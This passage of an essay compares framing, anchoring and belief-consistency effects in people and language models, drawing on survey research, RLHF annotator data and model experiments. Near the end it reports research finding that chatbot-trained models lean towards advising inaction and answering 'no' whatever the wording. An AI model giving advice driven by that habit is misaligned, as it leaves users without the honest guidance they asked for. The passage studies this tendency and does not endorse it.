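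John Zaller and Stanley Feldman make a similar argument about political opinions in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). On their account, most people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer according to the ones that come to mind. If 70% of a woman's considerations favour a policy and she answers according to the first one she thinks of, her answers will differ 42% of the time when an interviewer asks her twice (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A question that mentions the policy's cost will bring more of the opposing considerations to mind and make her more likely to oppose it.

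On this account she has no fixed answer, but she still has a disposition. Her neighbour, with only 30% of his considerations in favour, will support the policy much less often, and the difference between them will show up over many questions. The theory undermines the idea that one answer reveals one stored opinion, but it is consistent with people having stable tendencies, provided that their mix of considerations lasts.

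In some cases a disposition may not last, or may not exist at all. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their answers when interviewed again later. Political scientists call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude.

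Ghafouri and colleagues apply this to annotators, whose ratings developers use to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They treat agreement across equivalent wordings as one sign of a genuine preference, alongside stability over time, agreement with related attitudes and success in predicting behaviour. Critics apply much the same test to models.

One study tested for framing effects using a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful various requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. It compared each annotator's ratings within three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent in meaning. The two ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 70.8% of 281 comparisons, by 16 to 30 points in 12.5%, and by more than 30 in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in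 different technical language.

Three pairs are weak evidence for a general claim, and the two reactor requests are not quite the same. The first involves rapidly increasing reactivity and ignoring alarms, while the second involves maximising power and suppressing automatic shutdown. The annotators also never rated an identical request twice, so we can't separate the effect of wording from disagreement that would have occurred anyway.

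Another dataset suggests that this disagreement can be large. Its annotators sometimes scored the same exchange more than once, and one gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, mostly because the exchange gave nobody a reason to prefer anything, and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. These shares cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't mean that most ratings are non-attitudes.

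Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. But the scale could explain part of this pattern, because an annotator who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 can't be inconsistent by 15 points.

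They place people's answers on a scale from no preference to a firm one, rather than concluding that people lack values. They accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably use. If the same reasoning applies to models, a framing effect should lower our confidence in a particular answer without settling whether the model has any preferences.

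### Beliefs that contradict each other

People can contradict themselves in their beliefs about ordinary facts, not only in their preferences. In *Do Whales Have Hair?*, Sommer and Lombrozo asked people sets of three related questions. In one set, they asked whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals and whether all mammals have hair. Someone who answers no, yes and yes has contradicted herself.

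In the first experiment, half of the 500 participants saw the questions in that order and half saw them in reverse. In the reverse order, people had just thought about mammals when they reached the question about whales' hair, and 8% contradicted themselves, compared with 20.5% in the other order. The "I don't know" option reduced guessing, and Sommer and Lombrozo never counted that answer as part of a contradiction.

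Contradictory answers can come from misunderstanding. People may say that all ducks lay eggs and then that male ducks don't, because they first took the question to be about kinds of duck. In a second experiment, with 274 people, Sommer and Lombrozo included questions like this for comparison, let people revise their answers, and asked them to explain their decision.

Among people who contradicted themselves on questions like the one about whales, 42% blamed their own answers, compared with 8% on the misleading questions. By the strictest count, 8% of all participants contradicted themselves on a factual question, chose to revise and said their original answer had been wrong.

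Sommer and Lombrozo conclude that people correct contradictions only among beliefs that come to mind together. This explains how a person can believe that whales are mammals while denying something that follows from it. She still has the belief in most of the ways that matter, since she will state it if asked, use it in a quiz and rely on it when she notices a contradiction. When people with contradictory answers to questions of this kind chose to revise them, 97% of the revisions were towards consistency.

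Revision could be a useful test for models too. A researcher could show a model its contradictory answers and see whether it corrects them in a consistent direction. The researcher would need to give the model the option of keeping its answers, because a model that changes its answers whenever someone questions them would also appear to correct itself.

### What survives, and whether strong opinions help

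A great many human dispositions would fail a test of perfect invariance. A more modest test, whether differences between people remain visible when the wording changes, separates them quite well. Broad personality traits pass this test. In the human data that Meyer and colleagues analysed, response bias accounted for little of the variation between people. Willingness to take risks passes when researchers measure it with many self-reports, but does badly when they use a few laboratory choices.

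Preferences about a single unfamiliar choice often change with framing or order, as do verdicts on trolley cases, even among philosophers. Numerical estimates are the least stable. But someone who has no idea how many babies are born each day has no precise belief for an anchor to distort, so anchoring in such cases is poor evidence that her other beliefs are unstable. Opinions on public issues are moderately stable, though this varies by issue.

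Strong opinions ought to survive rewording better than weak ones, and *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing* offers a plausible explanation. It proposes that indifferent people cause the difference in results between asking whether the government should forbid something and asking whether it should allow it. Suppose that 40% of people want to ban a speech, 40% want to permit it and 20% don't care. If the indifferent people say no to both questions, 40% will say that the government should forbid the speech. But 60% will say that it should not allow it, because the 20% who don't care are now counted with those who want a ban.

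Holleman (1999) asked whether the forbid/allow difference arises when people work out their attitude or when they match it to the available answers. Her later paper *The Meanings of "Yes" and "No"* favours the second explanation. On this account, wording can change people's answers without changing their attitudes, because people need a stronger attitude to say yes to "forbid" than to say no to "allow". This is much like the separate thresholds that Smolin and Wilder fitted to models' answers.

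In *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects* (1988), Krosnick and Schuman found across many survey experiments that people who felt strongly about an issue, cared about it or were certain of their view were mostly no less susceptible than others to changes in question wording and order. The main exception was that people with weaker attitudes were more likely to choose a middle option when a question offered one.

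Schwitzgebel and Cushman found similar evidence among philosophers. Those who reported having had a stable opinion before the experiment showed framing and order effects as large as the others did. Asking people how firmly they hold a view is therefore a poor substitute for asking the question in different words.

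## Whether people have reasons or limits that excuse framing effects and models do not

The parity argument holds unless someone can name a difference that makes a framing effect stronger evidence against a disposition in a model than in a person. An excuse that only people have would be such a difference. Suppose a cautious person gives different answers because she took different information from the two wordings, or because she had only ten seconds to reply. Her inconsistency is weak evidence about her caution. A cautious model with neither excuse should answer cautiously both times, so inconsistency would be stronger evidence that it is not cautious.

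### Wording as a source of information

"Half full" and "half empty" are logically equivalent, but a listener can also learn from which one the speaker chose. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson found in *What a Speaker's Choice of Frame Reveals* (2003) that people were more likely to call a four-ounce cup holding two ounces of water "half empty" if it had been full earlier. Listeners, in turn, tended to guess that a "half empty" cup had started out full. Speakers used the starting level as a reference point for describing the present one.

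In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie describe a similar experiment they published in 2006. Participants rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with one black and five white sides, and others had the reverse. The researchers had secretly weighted the dice, so surprising results were common. When each colour came up three times, 83% of people with the mostly white die reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of people with the mostly black die. Three black rolls are more than expected from the mostly white die and fewer than expected from the mostly black one.

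A listener can use Bayes' rule to infer from the report which kind of die was probably rolled. Suppose she knows that each colour came up three times and thinks the two kinds of die equally likely. If the speaker says that black came up three times out of six, the probability that the die was mostly white is 0.83/(0.83 + 0.36), or 70%. If the speaker says that white came up three times, that probability is 0.17/(0.17 + 0.64), or 21%. Both sentences describe the same rolls, but she should draw different conclusions about the die. Sher and McKenzie therefore argue that two descriptions require the same response only if they are information equivalent, meaning that the speaker's choice between them reveals nothing relevant to the decision.

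A speaker's choice of frame can also reveal an opinion. Duchon and colleagues found in 1989 that people gave a research team a larger budget after reading that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than after reading that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie told people about either a brilliant team or a hopeless one, with the same success rate, and asked them to describe it to a manager. People were much more likely to mention successes when the team was brilliant. A manager who hears about successes therefore has some reason to think well of the team.

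These experiments show that frames carry information, but the framing effect could still have another cause. *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) tested whether this information causes the effect by giving some people the inferences that others had drawn from a frame. Students acting as basketball recruiters rated a player's value at 4.93 out of 10 if they read that he "made 40% of his shots" and 3.42 if they read that he "missed 60%". A second group read one of the two wordings and estimated the percentage of shots a typical player makes. Their estimates averaged 42% if they had read "made" and 49% if they had read "missed". Each member of a third group received one estimate from the second group and read that the player made 40% of his shots and missed 60%.

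Everyone in the third group saw the same balanced description of the player, but they rated him at 5.50 if the estimate they received came from someone who had read "made" and 4.46 if it came from someone who had read "missed". The inference alone produced a gap about two-thirds as large as the original. In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a smaller framing effect, as we would expect if they already knew how a typical player performs.

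The disease problem is harder to explain this way. It applies the same wording to both programmes, so using "saved" would have to signal that the speaker prefers the sure option to the gamble. Sher and McKenzie gave people full descriptions of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But both groups tended to describe the gamble with a mixture of "saved" and "die", so the experiment doesn't show what a speaker reveals by using "saved" for both programmes. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, still regard this explanation as unproven for risky choices.

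### "At least 200 people will be saved"

David Mandel offered a different explanation in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014). People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be. The sure option then saves 200 or more, while the gamble still saves 200 on average. If they take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, the sure option leaves 200 survivors or fewer. It would then be sensible to choose the sure option when the wording is "saved" and the gamble when it is "die".

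Yeo's *Framing effects from misleading implicatures* reports that Mandel asked 147 people how they had understood the numbers. Of these, 64% said "at least" and 30% said "exactly". The framing effect appeared in the first group but not the second. However, people may have reported whichever reading made sense of the choice they had just made, an objection Yeo credits to Chick and colleagues.

Mandel and Kelly (2024), in *When Half Is at Least 50%*, tested whether people read "half" as "at least half", without asking them to make a choice. In the first of three experiments, 902 people read a forecast that half of 1,000 civilians were either likely or unlikely to survive, or to die, and estimated how many would survive or die. If people read "half" as "at least half", those told that half were likely to survive should expect more than 500 survivors, and those told that half were likely to die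 should expect fewer. With "unlikely", the pattern should reverse. All three experiments supported these predictions. In two of them, people who answered this way tended to be better with numbers, so we can't dismiss the reading as carelessness.

Adding "exactly" to the disease problem tests more directly whether this reading causes the framing effect. Mandel did this with about 38 people in each group. The psychologists Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, writing as Joe and Leif (2013), in *Exactly*, compare his results with those of their colleague Uri Simonsohn, who runs the experiment in his classes:

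| Experiment | Sure option under "saved" | Sure option under "die" | Frame gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel, original wording | 58% | 26% | 32 points |
| Mandel, with "exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 points |
| Simonsohn's classes, with "exactly" (250 students) | 63% | 25% | 38 points |

The gap halved in Mandel's experiment, but the groups were so small that the reduction could easily be chance. When Joe and Leif repeated the experiment with about 98 people in each group, they found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly". McKenzie and colleagues add that framing effects also occur with gambles for money, where an "at least" reading seems implausible. Many people read the numbers as "at least", but that probably explains at most part of the effect.

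Research on incomplete descriptions has followed a similar course. The original sure option mentions the 200 people saved and leaves out the other 400, while the gamble covers everyone. In 1995, Kühberger found that the framing effect disappeared when the sure option mentioned both groups. But *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* repeated work by DeKay and Dou with a more representative sample of American adults and found a framing effect even when the options were fully described.

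### Conflicting values and missing preferences

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that some framing effects can be rational even if the wordings carry the same information. In *Rational Framing Effects* (2022), he discusses Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon would rather follow the will of the goddess Artemis than fail his ships and people. He would also rather fail them than murder his daughter. But following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez argues that both preferences can be rational, because each description draws attention to something that matters, and a rational person facing a conflict of values should be able to see it from more than one side.

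Critics can grant that Agamemnon has conflicting reasons but deny that he should have conflicting preferences. Looking at the act under both descriptions may help him find all the reasons, but he should then weigh them together, and his decision shouldn't depend on which description he heard last. Even McKenzie and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Bermúdez, note that he doesn't apply his account to simple problems like the disease problem.

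Their own defence is that a rational person needn't have a preference between every pair of options. A woman might value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact price at which buying it stops being worthwhile. If the hat costs $15 and the wording of an advertisement leads her to buy it, she hasn't made a mistake, and she wouldn't have made one by refusing. If she were exactly indifferent at $15, a one-dollar discount would settle the matter, but she is just as undecided at $14.

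Kahneman and Tversky believed that people who answer inconsistently wish they hadn't. Deborah Frisch asked such people in 1993, and only 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said they should treat the two versions of the disease problem alike. McKenzie and colleagues showed people both versions and found that about 20% changed their choice. On a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), those who changed gave answering differently an average rating of 1.3, while everyone else gave it 0.1. Arguments for and against consistency barely changed the ratings. But the results cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension check, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that Nielsen and Rehbeck got rather different results with another method.

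This defence protects people's rationality by conceding that they lack some preferences, but it leaves them with others. The woman in the shop would buy the hat at $5 and refuse it at $30 however the advertisement described it.

A model could have preferences with gaps of the same kind. Varying the number of people the sure option saves would reveal them, as in the proposed test for a stable attitude to risk. If wording affects the model's choices only when the sure option saves between, say, 150 and 250 people, the model has a stable preference outside that range. If wording still reverses its choices when the sure option saves 20 people or 580, a gap in its preferences is a poor excuse for the reversal. The same test works for people, so missing preferences give no reason to hold models to a stricter standard.

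### Whether a model can use the information in a frame

Models learn from text by people who mostly chose their frames for a reason. If people tend to write about survival rates when a treatment is promising and death rates when it is worrying, a model that predicts their text well should learn the connection. It may then rate a player lower after reading that he "missed 60%" for much the same reason as the student recruiters did. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) present this inference from frame choice as adaptive in human listeners, but it does not depend on the listener being human.

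Inferring extra information from a choice of wording often leads to mistakes in experiments, because researchers assign the wordings at random. This affects people and models equally. In ordinary use, the value of the inference depends on who chose the words. A surgeon who says that 10% of patients die, rather than that 90% survive, may know that other operations are safer. A patient who types the same sentence into a chatbot may have chosen those words only because she is frightened. Her fear might be a reason for a gentler reply, but it is not evidence about the risk of the operation.

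Researchers could test whether a model makes this distinction by telling it that an experienced surgeon chose the wording, or that the wording was chosen by coin toss. A model that uses wording as information should show a smaller frame gap after the coin toss. Researchers could also state the usual survival rate, so the model doesn't have to guess it, or add "exactly" to the numbers. They could easily repeat the experiment of Leong and colleagues by getting the estimate of a typical player in one conversation and supplying it in a new one.

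*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* reports that stating the missing probability made the models' advice much more consistent than telling them to calculate it did. Poor arithmetic therefore seems unlikely to be the main cause of the inconsistency. The models might have been inferring something about the speaker from the wording, or they might simply associate words about failure with saying no. Such an association would not excuse the framing effect, because it would change the advice even if the choice of words revealed nothing.

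When the choice of words carries information, both models and people have a reason to respond to it, which supports holding them to the same standard. Neutral changes, such as relabeling the options in a moral dilemma, carry no information about the dilemma, so neither a model nor a person has this excuse for reversing a judgment. How much inconsistency we should tolerate therefore depends on the kind of change, for models and people alike.

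### When it pays to stop thinking early

Limited time and attention might excuse people in a way that the information in frames doesn't. The most exact version of this idea concerns anchoring. In *The Anchoring Bias Reflects Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (2018), Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues model how a person makes a numerical estimate:

1. She starts from the anchor.
2. She considers a small random change to her estimate. She usually keeps the change if it makes the estimate more plausible, given what she knows, and usually drops it otherwise.
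3. She repeats this until further changes are no longer worth the effort, and reports where she has got to.

On average, each adjustment removes a similar proportion of the remaining bias, so early adjustments help more than later ones. Suppose that the anchor is a distance E from the estimate she would reach with unlimited time, and that each adjustment leaves a fraction r of the bias. After n adjustments, the remaining bias is E × rⁿ. If each unit of bias costs her k and each adjustment costs c, her total cost is:

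k × E × rⁿ + c × n

She should stop when the next adjustment would save her less than c. The table shows the best stopping point for an invented case in which the anchor is 100 units off and each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining bias.

| Cost of each adjustment | Cost of each unit of bias | Best number of adjustments | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 13 units |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 26 units |
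| 3 | 2 | 12 | 7 units |

In the first row, she stops after nine adjustments, with her estimate still 13 units too close to the anchor, because a tenth would cost 3 and reduce the bias by only 2.7 units. The other rows show the model's main predictions, that anchoring should be stronger when time costs more and weaker when errors cost more. In *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment* (2018), Lieder and colleagues confirmed both predictions with two experiments that controlled what people knew and varied the two costs separately. The predictions held whether people started from their own guess or from a number the researchers supplied.

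The theory explains why people stop adjusting early better than it explains why they start from an uninformative number. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment on African countries in the United Nations, the anchor came from a wheel of fortune. People had to compare their estimate with that number first, so it was on their minds, but a careful thinker could have started over from a different number.

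Limited effort may excuse much of human anchoring, but it excuses little of the framing effect in the disease problem. Working out that 400 people die if 200 of 600 are saved takes one subtraction. If people skipped it only to save time, more time should reduce the effect, but it didn't for the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study.

### What limits a model

A model has the whole prompt available when it answers, so it doesn't have to remember a question three sentences long. Nelson Liu and colleagues showed in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) that models of the time often missed information in the middle of long documents, but the usual framing experiments are far too short for this to matter.

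For a language model, the closest equivalent to a person's limited time is limited computation. A typical model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each word it produces. If it has to reply with a single letter, it can't write down intermediate results and build on them. Answering without a reasoning phase is therefore a limit, and it could hide a model's disposition much as hurrying could hide a person's.

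The excuse that Lieder and colleagues give people doesn't quite fit models. A person who stops adjusting an estimate saves her own time, and she can think for longer when a mistake would be serious. A conversational model that must answer at once does about as much computation for a single-letter reply about surgery as for one about lunch. A developer or user chose that limit, perhaps sensibly, to save money or get a quick reply. Those reasons may justify using the model that way, but they don't show that the model used its computation well.

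Reasoning models that can think longer about some questions than others are closer to the human case. Researchers could repeat the anchoring experiments while penalizing a model for each word of reasoning and varying the penalty for mistakes. If the model reasoned longer and anchored less when the penalty for mistakes rose, the excuse for humans would apply to it too. But models may not adjust gradually from an anchor. Bose found that one model followed anchors only where it had no knowledge of its own, which looks more like using the only clue available than like stopping an adjustment too early.

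An easy way to check whether limited computation excuses a particular framing effect is to let the model reason before it answers. If the gap between frames closes, the model's quick answers were a poor guide to its preferences. Some reasoning models show little or no framing effect. But reasoning doesn't always help, and Tosato and colleagues found that it made models' answers to personality questionnaires more variable.

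So the excuse supports holding a model that must answer at once to the same standard as a person in a hurry. It supports a stricter standard for a model with plenty of room to reason, at least for inconsistencies that more thought should remove, such as failing to notice that two descriptions are equivalent. But where a framing effect persists even after people reflect, as it did among the philosophers, that model should be held to the same standard as people.

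## Models that reproduce or exaggerate human effects, and whether they are imitating them

Researchers found framing effects in language models before ChatGPT was released. In 2022, Jones and Steinhardt tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on 704 variants of the disease problem. They varied the number of people at risk from 60 to 6,000 and the share the sure option would save from one-sixth to five-sixths, and they rotated the labels and positions of the options. The table compares how often GPT-3 and the students from 1981 took the gamble.

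| Share saved by the sure option | Gamble under "saved" | Gamble under "die" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, less than half | 11% | 60% | 49 points |
| GPT-3, half | 22% | 47% | 25 points |
| GPT-3, more than half | 84% | 94% | 9 points |
| Students in 1981, one-third | 28% | 78% | 50 points |

When the sure option saved less than half of the people, as in the original problem, GPT-3's gap was almost the same as the students'. The resemblance was weaker when the sure option saved more than half. Prospect theory predicts that people will still prefer the sure option under "saved", because saving three-quarters of the people has more than three-quarters of the value of saving everyone, but GPT-3 took the gamble 84% of the time. Jones and Steinhardt suspect that people might do so too, because the gamble is less risky at those odds, but they didn't test any people. If people don't, GPT-3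 reproduced the human result only when the numbers were close to those in the original problem.

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 two framings of the same choice about money. In one, the model has $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the other, it has $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Either way, the options are to end with $1,500 for certain or to take an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. GPT-3 gambled with a probability of 52% under the gain wording and 62% under the loss wording. When Kahneman and Tversky gave people nearly the same pair of problems in 1979, 16% gambled under the gain wording and 69% under the loss wording. GPT-3's gap was in the same direction as people's but only about a fifth as large.

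Binz and Schulz also warned that GPT-3's training data may have included famous experiments like these. Researchers call this contamination, a term that also covers descriptions of an experiment's results.

GPT-3's answers to some well-known puzzles suggest that this matters. In one, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the respondent must choose which to turn over to check that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 gave the accepted answer, A and 7, which most people miss. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, it answered A and K. A respondent who had worked out the answer would have chosen A and 7 both times.

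Early results conflicted on whether GPT-3 shows anchoring. Jones and Steinhardt asked it for 14 quantities, such as the length of the Mississippi, after stating that the true figure was above or below some number. When that number was 50% too high or too low, 12 of the 28 answers moved towards the anchor, 3 moved away from it, 4 stayed the same and 9 were gibberish. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 showed several other effects known from human psychology but no anchoring. With so few questions and so many unusable answers, neither result firmly supports a claim about GPT-3.

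### Larger gaps in later models

The six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested in November 2026 are more capable than GPT-3, but when they saw only the scenario, five of them had frame gaps well above the 20 to 30 points usual in humans. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 27 points. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and none used a reasoning phase in the test. Chandramouli and Gernand switched off Gemini's and asked every model to answer with a single letter.

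The researchers tested whether the gap would shrink if a model could read more before choosing. Over 11,519 choices, the models could open either no information cards or up to two, three or four of the seven available, on subjects such as cost, timing and the worst case. Each card had one line about each option.

| Model | Frame gap with no cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
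| GPT-4.1 | 62 points | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 points | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 points | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 points | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 points | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 points | 36 | 59 | 66 |

For most models, the gap between the two wordings was much smaller when they were given a few more details. But most of the details on the cards, such as a two-week delay or unknown side effects, counted against the gamble. Models that had gambled under the loss wording could have switched to the sure option for that reason, closing the gap because they now chose it almost every time under both wordings. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that wording affects models mainly when they have little other information.

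Something like this seems to have happened with Gemini. Its gap fell from 27 points to 7, but Chandramouli and Gernand's estimate of the effect of loss wording, in log odds, was about the same with four cards as with none. The wording may have influenced the model as much as before, but with less room to change the percentages. The cards also mixed the two wordings, since the benefits card mentioned what each option would save and the worst-case card mentioned what it would lose. And the models answered in one step without cards but in two steps with them, which could explain part of the drop.

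The study provides some evidence about contamination because each of its four topics appeared in both wordings. Once GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could read cards, nearly all of their remaining gap came from a disease outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". GPT-4.1 chose the sure option in 73% of these runs and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96% in every other scenario. The outbreak closely resembles the 1981 problem, so the models may have been following a familiar pattern. They may also have been reacting to the mention of deaths, and Chandramouli and Gernand didn't test which.

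Familiarity with the disease problem doesn't explain the gaps without cards well. Every model had a gap of at least 23 points even in the half of the data where the loss wording applied only to municipal equipment in a storm and a forest in a wildfire. Memorised answers about an epidemic wouldn't produce those gaps, but having learned more generally that people gamble to avoid losses might.

Chandramouli and Gernand also rephrased the scenarios without changing the numbers or the gain or loss wording. This should make no difference, but with cards available, GPT-4o-mini's frame gap differed by 35 to 48 points between versions, more than the whole human effect. For four of the other models, the difference was 12 points or less.

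### Why the 198 students are a weak comparison

Chandramouli and Gernand gave the same cards to 198 students at Penn State. When students opened no cards or one, they chose the sure option 69% of the time under the gain wording and 49% under the loss wording. The 19-point gap is close to the usual human figure, but the design makes it hard to interpret.

Every student first saw the outbreak and a threatened reserve fund in gain wording, then the storm and the wildfire in loss wording. No student saw a scenario in the opposite wording. If students care more about certainty when lives are at stake than when trees are, or if they were tired by the third question, the result would look like a framing effect. Students showed signs of fatigue, opening at most one card in 28% of the gain decisions and 54% of the later loss decisions.

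Decisions for which students opened two or more cards showed no clear gap. But students chose how many cards to open, and those who read more may already have been less susceptible to framing. Chandramouli and Gernand accept that the comparison can't show whether information reduces framing effects in people, and they don't compare the sizes of the human and model gaps. The larger human studies are a better benchmark for judging whether models exaggerate human effects, though they measure many people rather than repeated runs of one system.

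### A vote with two descriptions

Large wording effects are common across developers. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested 82 models from 11 families on a hypothetical vote in which everyone alive chooses A or B. Anyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B die unless enough others also choose B. In one version, the researchers told the model that it would survive if it chose A and could die if it chose B. In the other, they told it that everyone would survive if more than half chose B, and that those who chose B would die if more than half chose A.

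The models chose B in 4.3% of runs when the wording was about individual survival and in 68.8% when it was about everyone's survival, a gap of 64.5 points. The Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the DeepSeek models went only from 25% to 35%. Wang and Zhang used a temperature of 0.1, which tends to enlarge such gaps.

The study didn't include people, so it can't show that models exaggerate a human effect. Its two versions of the question are also less alike than "saved" and "die". They describe the same rules, except in an exact tie, but each states something that the reader has to work out from the other. The best choice also depends on what others will do. If a respondent assumes that everyone else is reading the same words, and that a description of shared survival will lead more of them to choose B, then B is safer under that description. Some of the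 64.5 points could therefore reflect a reasonable inference from the wording. Asking people the same question, and asking both people and models to predict how others would vote, would help separate this inference from a simple reaction to the words.

### Moral advice that leans towards "no"

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) provides the best evidence of exaggeration because it compares people and models on the same dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes its four studies. In the first, four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and a representative sample of 285 Americans considered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good. The moral dilemmas included whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices and whether to allow medically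 assisted suicide.

People often judge harm from acting more severely than equal harm from doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. In the moral dilemmas, the models had a stronger preference for doing nothing than the people did. In the other problems, the models were more altruistic than people, so they weren't simply more cautious overall.

A second study, with nearly 500 people, tested whether the models' answers depended on whether the question asked about acting or refraining. "Should she report her employer?" and "Should she keep quiet?" offer the same choice with the yes and no reversed. In an invented example, a model answers yes to 30% of questions about acting and 50% of questions about refraining. It therefore recommends doing nothing 70% of the time in the first form and 50% in the second. The average of 60% reflects its lean towards inaction, and the 20-point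 difference comes from its preference for answering "no".

Cheung, Maier and Lieder found such a preference in the models but not in people. An earlier version of their paper lists GPT-4o as an exception. The pattern also appeared in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. People's answers to these dilemmas stayed much the same when the question was reversed, so the reversal was close to a neutral change for them. Reversing a question isn't always neutral, as the surveys about forbidding and allowing speeches show.

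The models' preference for the word "no" raises doubts about whether their answers are moral judgments. Oh and Demberg (2025) argue in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that earlier conclusions about models' moral views are unreliable, because the way researchers presented the options distorted the answers. Cheung and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking about both courses of action, which let them measure the preference for inaction separately from the preference for "no".

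### Where the exaggeration comes from

If models pick up biases by imitating people, the biases should be present as soon as a model has learned to predict human text. In their last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1: one trained only to predict text, one trained further as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed both biases strongly.

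This is evidence against imitation as the source of these two biases. Centaur, which was trained to answer as people do in experiments, did not have them. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to make the model behave in ways the company and its users considered good. A chatbot that learns to avoid causing harm might well learn to advise against acting and to say no.

Such a tendency would be a disposition in the ordinary sense, since training has given the chatbot a lasting inclination that the text predictor lacks, but it could be a shallow one. A chatbot that answers no to both "Should she report her employer?" and "Should she keep quiet?" has a habit of saying no, and we can't infer from either answer what it thinks she should do. The comparison also covers only one family of models. A text predictor without chatbot training may answer questions erratically, which could hide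 a bias, though this wouldn't explain the result for Centaur.

Cheung and colleagues prompted models either to advise people or to emulate their decisions. A model told to emulate people is imitating them on instruction, so its answers measure how well it predicts people. Its advice is better evidence of its own tendencies, although it may still be describing what a cautious adviser would say.

How closely models resemble people also seems to depend on the kind of question. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave several families of models experiments that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. On questions about preferences, larger and more advanced models gave more humanlike answers. On questions about beliefs, such as judgments of probability, the advanced large models often gave rational ones. A likely reason is that many belief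 questions have correct answers, so developers can train a model to get them right. A choice between a sure gain and a gamble has no comparable correct answer, so the model still relies mainly on what people have written.

### Why a humanlike result proves little

A model with an attitude to risk like a person's would choose the sure option more often under "saved" than under "die". So would a model with no attitude to risk that had learned what people choose. By Bayes' rule, observing the gap multiplies the odds of the first explanation over the second by:

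P(gap | attitude to risk) / P(gap | imitation)

If both explanations give the gap a probability of 80%, this ratio is 1, and observing the gap doesn't favor either explanation, however large the sample. To tell them apart, researchers need a result that is more likely under one explanation than the other.

It may seem that exaggeration is such a result, because a good imitator should match the human figures and not overshoot them. But an imitator can easily overshoot. Suppose that a model has learned that a share p of people choose the sure option, and uses that share as its own probability. At a temperature of T, it will choose the sure option with probability:

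p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

At a temperature of 1, this equals p. At 0.5, the 72% and 22% from 1981 become 87% and 7%, and the gap grows from 50 points to about 80. The more usual human shares of 64% and 36% become 76% and 24%, and the gap grows from 28 points to 52. At a temperature of 0, either gap would be 100 points.

Chandramouli and Gernand used a temperature of 1, so the setting didn't enlarge their gaps. But training can sharpen a model's probabilities much as a lower temperature would, by rewarding the model for giving the answer that seems best instead of a representative mixture. A gap of 60 or 70 points might therefore come from a model that had learned which answer is typical under each wording and gave it most of the time, or from a model with a slight lean of its own and sharp probabilities.

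### Naming the experiment

Bose designed an experiment to separate these explanations, in four steps:

1. Give the model a classic problem in its textbook form, without mentioning psychology.
2. Give it the same problem, but state in the prompt which kind of experiment it is taking part in.
3. Replace the familiar content with invented content of the same structure. For framing, a fictional failure in logistics takes the place of the disease.
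4. Run the invented version with and without the name of the experiment, and compare the frame gap in all four conditions.

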